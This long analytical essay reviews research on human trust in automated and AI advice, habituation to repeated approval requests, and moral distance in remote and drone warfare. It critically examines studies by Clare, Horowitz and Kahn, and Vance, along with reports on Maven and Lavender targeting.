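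Among gamers, the comments changed behaviour as well as trust ratings. Gamers who had read complaints asked for new plans more often and requested more searches than those who had read praise. They covered 66.0 per cent of the area, compared with 59.6 per cent. Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) summarise this as a 10 per cent improvement in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, and conclude that gamers may be prone to automation bias. The comments also changed non-gamers' trust ratings, but not their behaviour.

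The 10 per cent figure comes from comparing only five gamers who had read complaints with six who had read praise. The difference in coverage had a p-value of 0.086, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve. Even if each mission is counted separately, Clare's reported averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a 14-point advantage for the distrustful gamers to a 1-point disadvantage. In a group of five, one player who covered 15 points more than the others would raise the average by three points, nearly half the gap.

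Clare also decided to study gamers closely after finding that gaming predicted how busy people were and that one version of the experiment had more gamers than another. The versions set different standards on a chart of the operator's progress. When he compared only gamers who had seen the lower standard, the p-value fell to 0.046, but that left eight missions on each side, the work of about four people. The 10 per cent result justifies a larger experiment, but armies should not use it to choose recruits. The Psychologist overstated the evidence when it wrote that gamers' tendency to overtrust automation "has long been known".

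It is not clear that the gamers' extra trust did any harm. Across the whole sample, gaming was almost uncorrelated with the area covered (0.008), and gamers were somewhat better at keeping track of targets once they had found them. Gamers flew five of the 14 missions in which somebody wrongly destroyed a target, which is about their share of the participants. Perhaps they did trust the scheduler too much and made up for it by working faster. The freed-attention hypothesis predicts that they would work faster, but it also predicts that people with time to spare will make fewer errors of judgement, and the gamers made about as many as everyone else.

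A larger study supports the link between gaming and trust. In *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress*, 101 people supervised several simulated drones for an hour, with tasks that included releasing weapons. Those with more gaming experience did better on a demanding surveillance task, and they trusted the automation more when conditions were demanding. That extra trust could be misplaced, or a sensible way to handle a heavy workload.

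### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, expected excessive trust in AI to rise and then fall as people became more familiar with AI in general. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. People with a little knowledge would feel confident without knowing enough to recognise AI's limits. They drew on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

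The researchers tested this on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries that included the United States, China and Russia. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wing tips, and practised five times with feedback. They then completed ten rounds in which the picture was partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, after answering, they received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right, and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

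When the advice came from AI, people with the least AI background changed their answers 20 per cent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 per cent among people with intermediate levels of background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. The background score combined factual knowledge, practical experience and familiarity (how much people had heard or read about AI). Familiarity alone showed the steepest rise, from 19 to 29 per cent, before the figure fell to 22 per cent.

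The rise is better supported than the fall. Background scores could run from 0 to 1, but three-quarters of people scored below about 0.31, and the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86. Starting from 20 per cent for people with no background, the published equation gives about 19 per cent at a score of 0.86 and reaches 16 per cent only at 1. The position of the peak is also uncertain, because the raw averages put it at a score of about 0.2 and the equation at about 0.4.

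A more basic problem is that the 25 per cent figure includes good changes of mind as well as bad ones. An operator who mistakes an enemy aircraft for a friendly one, then corrects herself on the software's advice, is counted alongside someone who abandons a right answer for a wrong one. The curve therefore shows who is more easily swayed by AI advice, but not whether this reflects automation bias or good sense.

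Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly in practice and compared changes that corrected a mistake with changes that introduced one. The share that were corrections rose with AI background, from around 50 per cent to nearly 70. This suggests that AI background may help people recognise good advice, at least when they are unsure of themselves.

Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice aircraft right later changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Learning what a mortar tube looks like from above could therefore affect the drone operator's reliance on the software as much as learning how the software works.

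### Cadets and the public

Most of those 9,000 people will never have to identify aircraft as part of their job. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main comparison used only the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

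| Measure, easy rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows measure the same behaviour as a share of different totals. Members of the public followed wrong advice in nine out of 100 rounds with AI advice. The advice was wrong in only about half of the 100 rounds, so they followed it in nine of the roughly 50 rounds where it was wrong, or 18 per cent. The second row is also adjusted for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice scores, and background in and beliefs about AI, though the adjustment makes little difference here.

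The second row is more useful for judging oversight, because the figures in the first row would fall if the software made fewer mistakes, even if its users were no more careful. On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

### When keeping a right answer counts as rejecting advice

The third row seems to show that both groups rejected almost all the correct advice they received. Taken literally, it means that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of all rounds, which is nearly nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice if about half the advice was correct.

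The explanation is that Kahn and colleagues counted cadets as following advice only if they switched their answers to match it. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly and kept her answer after the AI gave the same one therefore appears to have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

According to the paper, the researchers selected cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. That would have avoided the problem, but the totals suggest that the table also includes the other cases. Each person saw five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have had about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, very close to the 516 reported. The total should have been far smaller if the researchers had kept only the contradictions.

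The cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most rounds with correct advice they probably already had the right answer. The figure of about 45 per cent is therefore not a rate of algorithm aversion, and the similarity between the groups does not show that they were equally averse. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

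The same coding affects the figures for wrong advice, but there it probably makes the cadets' advantage look smaller than it was. In a choice between friend and enemy, a person can switch to a wrong answer only if her first answer was right. The public got only 52 per cent right in the practice rounds, close to chance, so they had fewer right answers to abandon than the cadets. If both groups were as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice, the cadets gave up a right answer about 11 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public about 35 per cent. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and nothing hidden.

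### Did experience with AI protect the cadets?

The cadets' AI background does not appear to explain why they were more careful than the public. They scored higher than the public on every measure of AI background, and West Point teaches all its students about AI. But when Kahn and colleagues included both AI background and group in a statistical model, whether someone was a cadet predicted whether they would follow wrong advice, while their AI background did not.

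This does not rule out an effect of AI background. In the model, each extra step in background has the same effect, so the model could miss the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn found in the earlier survey. The background score also counts things like whether a person has used a translation app and knows that it uses AI. It hardly measures what an officer learns by studying how a targeting system fails.

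The two groups differed in many other ways. The academy had selected the cadets, and all of them had gone through military training. The cadets were American and 72 per cent were men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43 per cent men. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and AI tools became much more common in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying an aircraft from a guide does not depend on knowing about technology. That is reasonable for identification, but people's willingness to believe an algorithm could easily have changed.

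Military experience may matter in its own right. In Clare's experiment, five of the 48 participants had served or were serving. After the missions, they gave the scheduler an average trust score of 0.8 on a scale from −28 to 44, while the civilians averaged 14.3. Five people are far too few to settle the question, but their low scores are a little more surprising because three of them had read the favourable comments beforehand.

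The cadets also responded more than the public to how their adviser was described. They switched answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told it was extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. For the public, the two figures were almost identical. In this experiment the description did not indicate whether a suggestion was right, so responding to it did not help the cadets. In a real unit, however, an operator who relies more on a well-tested system than on an untested one is showing something close to calibrated trust.

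The most cautious reading is that some mixture of selection, training and skill at the task made the cadets harder to mislead. The academy could find out whether education about AI plays a part by teaching half of a year group about it before the test and the other half afterwards.

### Whether people trust what they find easy

An interface can also be easy to use for people with no experience of games or AI. Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski studied this in *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, using Playbook, a NASA program that lets astronauts plan their own day by dragging activities onto a timeline. Playbook marks in red any activity that breaks a rule. Thirty-one people used it to arrange 24 activities in each of nine trials, then filled in one questionnaire about trust and another about their experience of using the program.

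People who liked using Playbook trusted it more. Trust had a correlation of 0.69 with how attractive they found the program and 0.64 with how efficient they found it. Trust had no significant correlation with their general readiness to trust automation, their confidence with technology or the workload they reported. The weakest usability correlation, 0.41, was with perspicuity, or how easy the program is to understand and learn. Perspicuity is the part of usability closest to what armies hope to gain from a familiar control. Because there were so few participants, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.67.

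These correlations do not show that ease of use causes trust. People who trust a program may feel more relaxed and so find it easier to use. Some people may also give high ratings on every questionnaire. Part of the correlation comes from overlap between the two questionnaires, since the usability questionnaire covers dependability and the trust questionnaire asks whether the system is dependable and reliable.

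These results also don't show whether ease of use leads to overtrust. Playbook worked reliably throughout and gave no faulty warnings or bad suggestions for people to catch, so those who rated it highly were right to do so. Marquez and colleagues treat the link between ease of use and trust as good news and recommend making such tools even easier to use, because astronauts far from Earth will need tools they can trust. That makes sense for a program that works. But with a targeting aid that mislabels vehicles at dusk, extra trust gained from a pleasant screen would be dangerous, because it would apply to wrong labels as well as right ones.

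*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to that danger. In the study, 63 people tried an AI tool for reviewing research literature that made them stop at set points to check its work. They rated it as easy to use, and after only a short session, 22 of them (35 per cent) also gave a high rating to trusting its summaries without further checking. The average rating was close to neutral, but a sizeable minority felt that checking was unnecessary despite the checkpoints. The study recorded how much people said they trusted the tool, not how many errors they missed, and Skitka's pilots had shown how far the two can differ.

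Clare's experiment comes closest in this research to a test of cause and effect. He randomly chose who would read favourable comments calling the scheduler easy and intuitive, and those people trusted it more. However, the same comments also called it fast and smart, so there is no way to tell which description increased their trust. Everyone used the same screen, so the comments changed only what people had heard about the software.

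A proper test would compare how often operators catch the same software's mistakes when using an easy interface and an awkward one, with the evidence equally visible in both. Otherwise, operators might catch more mistakes with the easy interface only because it showed the irrigation pipes more clearly.

### The kind of familiarity each study measured

| Study | What people were familiar with, or found easy | What the researchers measured |
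|---|---|---|
| Clare | Video games | Trust ratings, area covered, wrongly destroyed targets |
| Horowitz and Kahn | AI in general | Changes of answer after advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | AI in general, alongside military education | Changes to a wrong answer |
| Marquez and colleagues | An easy program | Trust ratings |
| *Usable Is Not Enough* | An easy program | Stated trust in unchecked output |

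The table does not cover long experience with one particular system. Clare's participants used the scheduler for less than an hour, yet 42 per cent said afterwards that their trust had fallen during the missions and 17 per cent that it had risen. Several complained that it had ignored urgent tasks or sent vehicles in directions that made no sense. People who get to know a visibly imperfect system seem to trust it less, whereas the earlier research on steady reliability suggests that they would come to trust a system more if it rarely failed. Neither result shows how five hundred hours of use would affect trust.

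None of these researchers varied the physical controller either. Clare's gamers supervised their vehicles with a mouse and keyboard, so any extra trust they had did not come from using a gamepad. An army would therefore not remove that trust by issuing a different controller, or create it by giving an Xbox controller to a recruit who has never played a game.

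## How repeated approval requests wear down attention

An operator who starts her shift with well-calibrated trust may still look less carefully at the ninetieth proposal than at the first. The harm this does depends partly on whether the machine waits for her answer or goes ahead without one.

### Approval or veto

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT set out a ten-level scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. At level 5, the computer acts only if the human approves, which researchers call having a human "in the loop" or "management by consent." At level 6, the computer acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, which they call having a human "on the loop" or "management by exception."

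| What the operator does | Machine acts only if she approves | Machine acts unless she vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Looks away | The strike waits | The strike goes ahead |
| Presses the usual button without reading | The strike goes ahead | She closes the notice and the strike goes ahead |
| Spots an error in time | She refuses | She cancels |

Requiring approval for each strike protects people near the target when the operator is distracted, though it also delays sound strikes. But if she has approved so many proposals that she presses the button without thinking, the requirement protects them little better than a veto would.

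Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two arrangements in 2002, along with manual control, in simulations where one person supervised up to four drones. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that people performed best and had the best situation awareness under management by consent. A follow-up by Ruff's group found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell also object that the two studies did not separate the automation of flying, navigation and weapons, so it is hard to tell which decisions benefited from the approval step.

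In their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell automated the flying, kept the help with navigation constant and varied only the help with scheduling and firing. Twelve people, three at each of four levels of automation, supervised four simulated drones on strike missions. At the highest level, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it, using a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. Occasionally a message in a chat window removed a target from the list, and the operator had to make sure no drone attacked it.

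People with the veto had less to do and scored highest on questions about what was currently happening, although the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. Yet they destroyed more wrong targets than two of the other three groups. An earlier report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), found that the veto arrangement did best on several measures but led to drones destroying friendly targets more often.

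This is weak evidence against vetoes. The 12 participants destroyed a total of eight wrong targets in roughly 60 opportunities, and the differences between levels of automation were not statistically significant. People who fired by hand with the least help also made more of these errors than the two middle groups. The experiment also had no true approval group. The closest group received suggestions for rearranging the schedule, and it did worst overall because its members kept asking to postpone strikes to avoid busy periods the software had predicted. Each mission lasted only 30 minutes, too short to show how people review proposals late in a long shift.

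### Habituation and the long watch

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal. On one standard account, people form a mental model of a signal when they first see it, then automatically compare later signals with that model. If a new signal seems to match, they rely on the model and look less closely at the signal itself. This is usually helpful, because nobody could work while giving full attention to every routine message. But it can lead an operator to miss the difference between two strike proposals that look almost identical on a screen when only one identifies the right truck.

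Unlike a tired operator, who responds weakly to everything, a habituated operator responds weakly only to the familiar signal and others like it. Her response partly recovers after a rest, and changing the signal can also revive it.

People also become worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s because radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing echoes. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half-hour.

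Operators who face a steady queue of approval requests mainly risk habituation, while those watching a veto screen that rarely needs an answer mainly risk a decline in vigilance. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, warn that false alarms also tire operators, make it harder for them to stay alert, and make them less accurate at telling threats from harmless objects.

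### Three weeks of phone warnings

Some of the best evidence on repeated requests comes from computer security, where researchers can show people many warnings and know which ones they should have obeyed. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and their colleagues began with brain imaging. In *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, they found that activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply by the second time people saw a warning, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier.

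In a longer study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned 15 people's brains and tracked their eyes every day for a working week. Participants saw 260 pictures a day, including 20 warnings that appeared four times without changing and 20 whose appearance varied, for instance with a red background or a jiggling movement. The average number of times their eyes came to rest on a picture fell from 9.1 on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. It declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

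Fewer glances do not necessarily mean worse judgement, since someone who knows a warning well may need less time to read it. The researchers therefore ran a field experiment in which 102 students used their own phones for three weeks. Each weekday, the students downloaded and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, they saw a list of the permissions the app requested. They had been told to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording through the microphone at any time, and had passed a quiz on this rule.

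At the start, the students refused 87 per cent of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55 per cent, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76 per cent. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and more than a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission. They therefore missed more errors over time, even though the errors were common, easy to recognise and spread over several weeks.

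The students may also have sensibly stopped worrying after they installed a few risky apps and saw nothing bad happen. That may explain part of the decline, but both groups could have learned the same lesson, so it does not easily explain why changing the warning's appearance helped. The analysis covered only risky apps, though, and the changing warnings may also have made students refuse more safe ones, which would be a real problem on a battlefield.

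The number of requests matters as well as their appearance. In earlier research that Vance and colleagues review, people clicked through a rapid series of identical boxes before the text changed, and only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds.

### When a warning looks like a routine notice

Habituation can also spread from one message to another. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and drawings. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" on a small box that reported their score. Half of them saw a security message or a picture of a yellow duck instead of the first score notice, and the others saw one after 14 score notices.

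One warning, a request for permission, looked very much like the score notice. On the published figures, about 25 per cent of people accepted it when it came first, and about 46 per cent accepted it after the 14 notices. Acceptance of a request to install a browser extension, which looked fairly similar to the notice, increased less, and that increase was less certain. Acceptance did not increase significantly for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet.

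The researchers included the duck to test whether people were simply tired. People dismissed it no faster after 14 notices than when it came first, which suggests that the effect was specific to boxes resembling the notice. But the security messages differed in content as well as appearance. People may have been suspicious of an unexpected program regardless of how many notices they had seen. The researchers acknowledge that growing absorption in the task could also have played a part.

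A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), supports the finding with two field experiments and another brain-imaging study. It also suggests that the carry-over can occur even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification. If so, an operator might know that a strike request is not a battery notice and still respond to it too quickly. Making warnings look different, or requiring a different action to respond, reduced the effect.

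### Everyday dialog boxes on a weapon screen

None of these experiments involved weapons, so applying their results to the drone operator's tablet is an inference. Suppose the tablet uses the same white box and blue button for a low battery, a map update and a proposed strike. When the software proposes striking the pickup truck, she has already pressed that button 40 times that morning, and thousands of times on her own phone. She could be habituated to the box before she sees her first strike request, and so be more likely to approve it before looking for the irrigation pipes.

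A familiar screen layout could lower scrutiny in this way, as one of the rival hypotheses predicts. This mechanism would not apply to a familiar handset used only for steering. A gamepad might cause a similar problem if the button that approves a strike is also the one players use to skip through menus, but the warning studies did not test this.

The effect could be weaker in military use. An operator who knows that people may die has a stronger reason to read an approval request than a student choosing an app, and some military groups, such as the West Point cadets, are harder to mislead than the public. But the operator may also see many more requests than the students did, with less time for each and far fewer errors among them. Attention will probably still fall, but it is hard to predict by how much.

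Advice on making screens efficient can help operators stay attentive or make it harder. Doroftei and colleagues recommend grouping related alerts and limiting repeats, which should give operators fewer messages to get used to. They also recommend fewer clicks and one-click controls for turning a camera, checking a classification or passing a threat to the right authority. One click works well for turning a camera but would be risky for approving an attack.

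### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula shows why small losses of attention matter when there are many requests. Let *N* be the number of proposals, *p* the share of them that are wrong and *c* the catch rate. Then:

*expected missed errors = N × p × (1 − c)*

The last term is the share of wrong proposals the reviewer approves. In this invented example, an easier interface doubles the number of proposals one operator reviews in a week, and she becomes less careful.

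| Situation | *N* | *p* | *c* | Expected missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old interface | 100 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Easier interface, same care | 200 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Easier interface, less care | 200 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 4 |

Her catch rate falls by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, so the share of errors she misses doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4. Because she also reviews twice as many proposals, she misses four times as many errors. To keep the expected number of missed errors at one, she would have to raise her catch rate to 0.9, or the software's error rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 1.25 per cent.

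Habituation could cause similar harm even if *N* did not rise. If an operator's catch rate fell from 87 to 55 per cent, as it did among students shown phone warnings that never changed, she would miss about three and a half times as many errors.

The formula treats the three quantities as independent, but in practice they affect one another. More proposals leave less time for each, which can lower *c*. A long run of accurate advice can lower it too. The formula also treats every error as equally serious and ignores sound proposals that the reviewer rejects. The same formula applies to someone who approves an AI coding agent's steps one at a time, though most errors there do less harm.

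### Maven and the demand for more targets

Armed forces have strong reasons to raise *N*. The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources, identifies possible targets and helps staff choose weapons. Kahn and colleagues report that with this system, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

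Many of the 2,000 were probably gathering information and passing it on, so each of the 20 did not necessarily have to judge 100 times as many targets. Automating the gathering and passing on of information could greatly help the people making the decisions. The comparison shows how much a small team can produce but gives little evidence of how many mistakes it catches.

The United States then used Maven in its air war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS, reports that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days,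 or about 340 a day.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war. The figures also count only targets that the military struck, whereas *N* includes proposals that people rejected. Enough reviewers could have checked this many targets carefully.

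Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He also said AI tools can do in seconds what once took hours or days, according to RTÉ. Neither statement gives the catch rate, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* describes unprecedented use of the system during the war, at 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process), but this figure also measures volume rather than the catch rate.

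On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. US officials said an ongoing investigation had determined that the United States was responsible, according to a New York Times report cited by the Arms Control Association. Al-Monitor mentions reports that the school occupied a building once used as a military complex. The strike shows how many people a single missed error can kill, but these facts alone do not establish that a reviewer approved a bad suggestion from Maven. An out-of-date target list could lead to the same mistake without any AI.

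### How long officers looked at Lavender's suggestions

The best-known allegation of hasty approval concerns Lavender, which Israel used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a suggested target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military replied that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

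In a footnote citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues write that the claim in initial reports that operators had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". They say that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders would accept under their rules of engagement.

The two accounts disagree about review times, and the public evidence does not show which is right. Practice could also have differed between units or changed during the war. But the problems the accounts describe could occur together. Hasty review lowers the catch rate, while a commander who accepts less certain identifications raises the other two terms, because the software then proposes more people and a larger share of them are wrong. In the invented example, a looser threshold might double *N* from 100 to 200 and *p* from 0.05 to 0.10. Even if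 the operator still caught 80 per cent of the errors, the expected number of misses would rise from one to four, the same increase as when she became less careful.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, giving officers more time would not have fixed the main problem. More time would help only if officers had evidence that could show an identification was wrong and were free to reject it.

### Spending the time that software saves

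Faster tools can leave people as much time for each decision as before, or more. Suppose an analyst spends 25 minutes assembling the evidence on a target and five minutes judging it, so she can review 16 targets in an eight-hour shift. New software cuts the assembly to one minute. Her commander can ask for 80 targets a shift and still leave her five minutes to judge each one. He can also ask for 40, which gives her 11 minutes each, or keep the number at 16, which gives her 29.

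With 40 targets, the unit reviews two and a half times as many as before, and she has more than twice as long to think about each. If the extra time raised her catch rate from 0.8 to 0.95, and 5 per cent of the proposals were still wrong, the expected number of missed errors per shift would fall from 0.16 to 0.10. This applies the freed-attention hypothesis to a whole unit, and it is a good argument for such software.

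The benefit of having eleven minutes for each target depends on the analyst using the extra time to check. It would be much smaller if the analyst spent ten of those minutes waiting for the next target. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that the people with the veto had become too complacent to compare the software's planned attacks closely with the updated list.

Commanders also face pressure to choose the 80 targets. A speaker at a Palantir event covered by Al-Monitor argued that a system that cuts the process from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* treats how quickly militaries are giving up deliberation for speed as a deeper question than how many targets they can hit. Giving up deliberation may be unavoidable against an incoming missile, but if the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, a commander can often give the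 analyst her 29 minutes.

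## Whether game-like controls make killing feel less serious

An analyst with 29 minutes to judge a target may still judge it badly if the decision doesn't feel serious. Critics of remote warfare fear that screens and game-like controls make operators kill people as lightly as they would in a game. This fear involves several possible causes, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

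### The "PlayStation" warning

In June 2010 Philip Alston, the UN investigator on extrajudicial executions, called for a halt to CIA drone strikes on suspected militants. He warned that killings ordered far from the battlefield could lead to a "Playstation" mentality, according to Reuters' *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010). He also said that only regular armed forces with proper oversight should carry out such strikes, and only when they could not capture the person alive. These further objections would apply whatever controls the pilots used.

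Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn had made a related argument in 1992, that computers can weaken people's sense of moral agency, meaning their sense that they are the ones acting and are responsible for the results. Someone who handles one small part of a large automated system may not see what her actions are for, and may blame the computer when something goes wrong. When Friedman and a colleague later interviewed 29 computer science students, the students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors, despite knowing how computers work.

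Mary Cummings, who later helped design the phone interface for drones, applied the idea to weapons in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004). A moral buffer separates a person from the consequences of her actions and lets her feel less responsible for them. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings suggested that a weapon interface could become a moral buffer because it puts the target far away, may look like a leisure game, and may make it seem that the software made the decision.

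Cummings criticised the screen of a planning tool that officers used to commit weapons, ships, aircraft and troops to a mission. Its help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, which she thought could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning. This is plausible, but she did not compare planners who saw the dog with planners who didn't.

Another of her examples is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. A doctor at the bedside could use its estimate to avoid responsibility for a painful decision, by telling herself that the computer had chosen to turn off life support. The buffer here comes from deferring to the machine's advice rather than from distance or anything like a game, so it can occur with any kind of controller, or without one.

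There is some evidence that a sense of responsibility affects judgement. In an experiment that Cummings cites, Skitka's group told some people that they would have to justify their performance in a flight simulation. These people followed less wrong advice and missed fewer events than those who did not expect to explain themselves. If game-like controls made operators feel less accountable, they might well catch fewer errors, but the experiment did not test whether controls have that effect.

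### Four causes that can vary separately

A drone strike can resemble a game in at least four ways, each of which could change while the others stayed the same.

| Possible cause | How it could vary in the mission against the truck | What a test would change |
|---|---|---|
| Physical distance | The operator is beyond the village, or on another continent | Only where she sits |
| Look of the screen | She sees sharp video of people, or icons on a map | Only the picture |
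| Feel of the controller | She fires with a gamepad trigger, or a guarded switch on a console | Only the handset |
| Rewards | Her unit earns points for destroying the mortar, or earns nothing | Only the points |

Replacing a joystick with a gamepad changes how the controller feels, but not how far away the target is or whom the operator sees on her screen. Evidence about the effects of distance, pictures or points therefore can't show whether the gamepad makes killing feel less serious.

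### Shocks and ladybirds

The best-known evidence on distance comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. Volunteers believed they were giving another person increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. According to Cummings, 35 per cent refused to continue when the victim was in another room, compared with 70 per cent when they could see him. The 70 per cent figure comes from a version in which the volunteer had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate. When the victim sat in the same room without this contact, 60 per cent refused.

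Milgram's volunteers used the same panel of switches each time, so the controls can't explain the difference. He also studied obedience to an authority urging them on, which is not quite the same as how serious the act felt to them.

In a closer test, Abraham Rutchick and colleagues reported in 2017 that people killed more insects with a machine in another room than with one in the same room. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with more questions about how it felt. Three of the six researchers, including Rutchick, had worked on the first study. The team told students they were testing a device that crushed ladybirds to make dye and extract DNA. The machine held ten ladybirds, and the students had to kill at least two but could kill as many as they liked. No insects actually died, because the switch only made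 a noise.

Half the students sat two feet from the machine. The others sat in another room, two feet from a computer screen, and watched the machine by video. The researchers excluded ten people who had not believed the story, which left 205.

| Average result | Same room | Another room | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybirds killed beyond the required two | 4.37 | 4.96 | Easily (p = 0.19) |
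| Negative feelings, from 1 to 9 | 5.91 | 5.06 | Probably not (p = 0.003) |

Rutchick's first experiment found a significant difference in killing but not in negative feelings, while the second found one in negative feelings but not in killing. All the differences were in the same direction. The second experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect on killing about twice as large as the one it found, but could easily have missed a smaller one. Remoteness probably makes killing insects somewhat less unpleasant, and may lead people to kill slightly more of them.

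Katz and colleagues also found a statistical path from remoteness, through weaker negative feelings, to more killing. This finding calls for caution because the students rated their feelings after they had finished, so those who had killed eight may have told themselves that it wasn't so bad.

The experiment varied both the distance and how the students viewed the task, because only the remote group watched on a screen. The two groups did not differ significantly in how real or vivid they found the task, although one might expect a screen to make it feel less real. The remote students did feel further away, and this was the only suggested explanation that the results supported.

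Killing ladybirds is very different from killing people, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge. The students, like the soldiers in Cheng's gunnery task, had no wrong targets to avoid, so the experiment could not show whether remoteness harms judgement. An operator could feel less upset about a strike and still check the truck bed just as carefully, or more carefully if strong feelings would have distracted her.

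### Changing only the picture, or only the controller

The closest experiments on the effect of the picture alone involve dividing money. They use the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split a sum with a partner who has no say. Nautilus' *How We're Becoming Bigger Jerks Online* describes three experiments in which researchers either blurred the partner's face or left it clear, using photographs in two and a live video call in the third. People kept more for themselves when the face was blurred.

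This suggests that the look of the screen can matter even when the distance between people stays the same. A drone operator who sees grey shapes in a thermal image might find it easier to fire than one who sees a face. But keeping a few extra dollars is very different from killing someone, and blurring a face is not the same as making a display look like a game, since modern games often show faces in great detail.

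No known experiment changes only the controller, or only how realistic a weapon display looks, and measures how people feel about killing or how well they choose targets, though one may exist. In *Minimal Effort, Maximum Impact*, a paper on humanoid robots that people steer in fights, Wester, Schneiders and Anthis (2026) also report "significant gaps" in research on how interfaces affect responsibility for remotely controlled robots. They worry that a single button press can now set off complex and consequential actions. They offer this as a reason for research and did not run an experiment.

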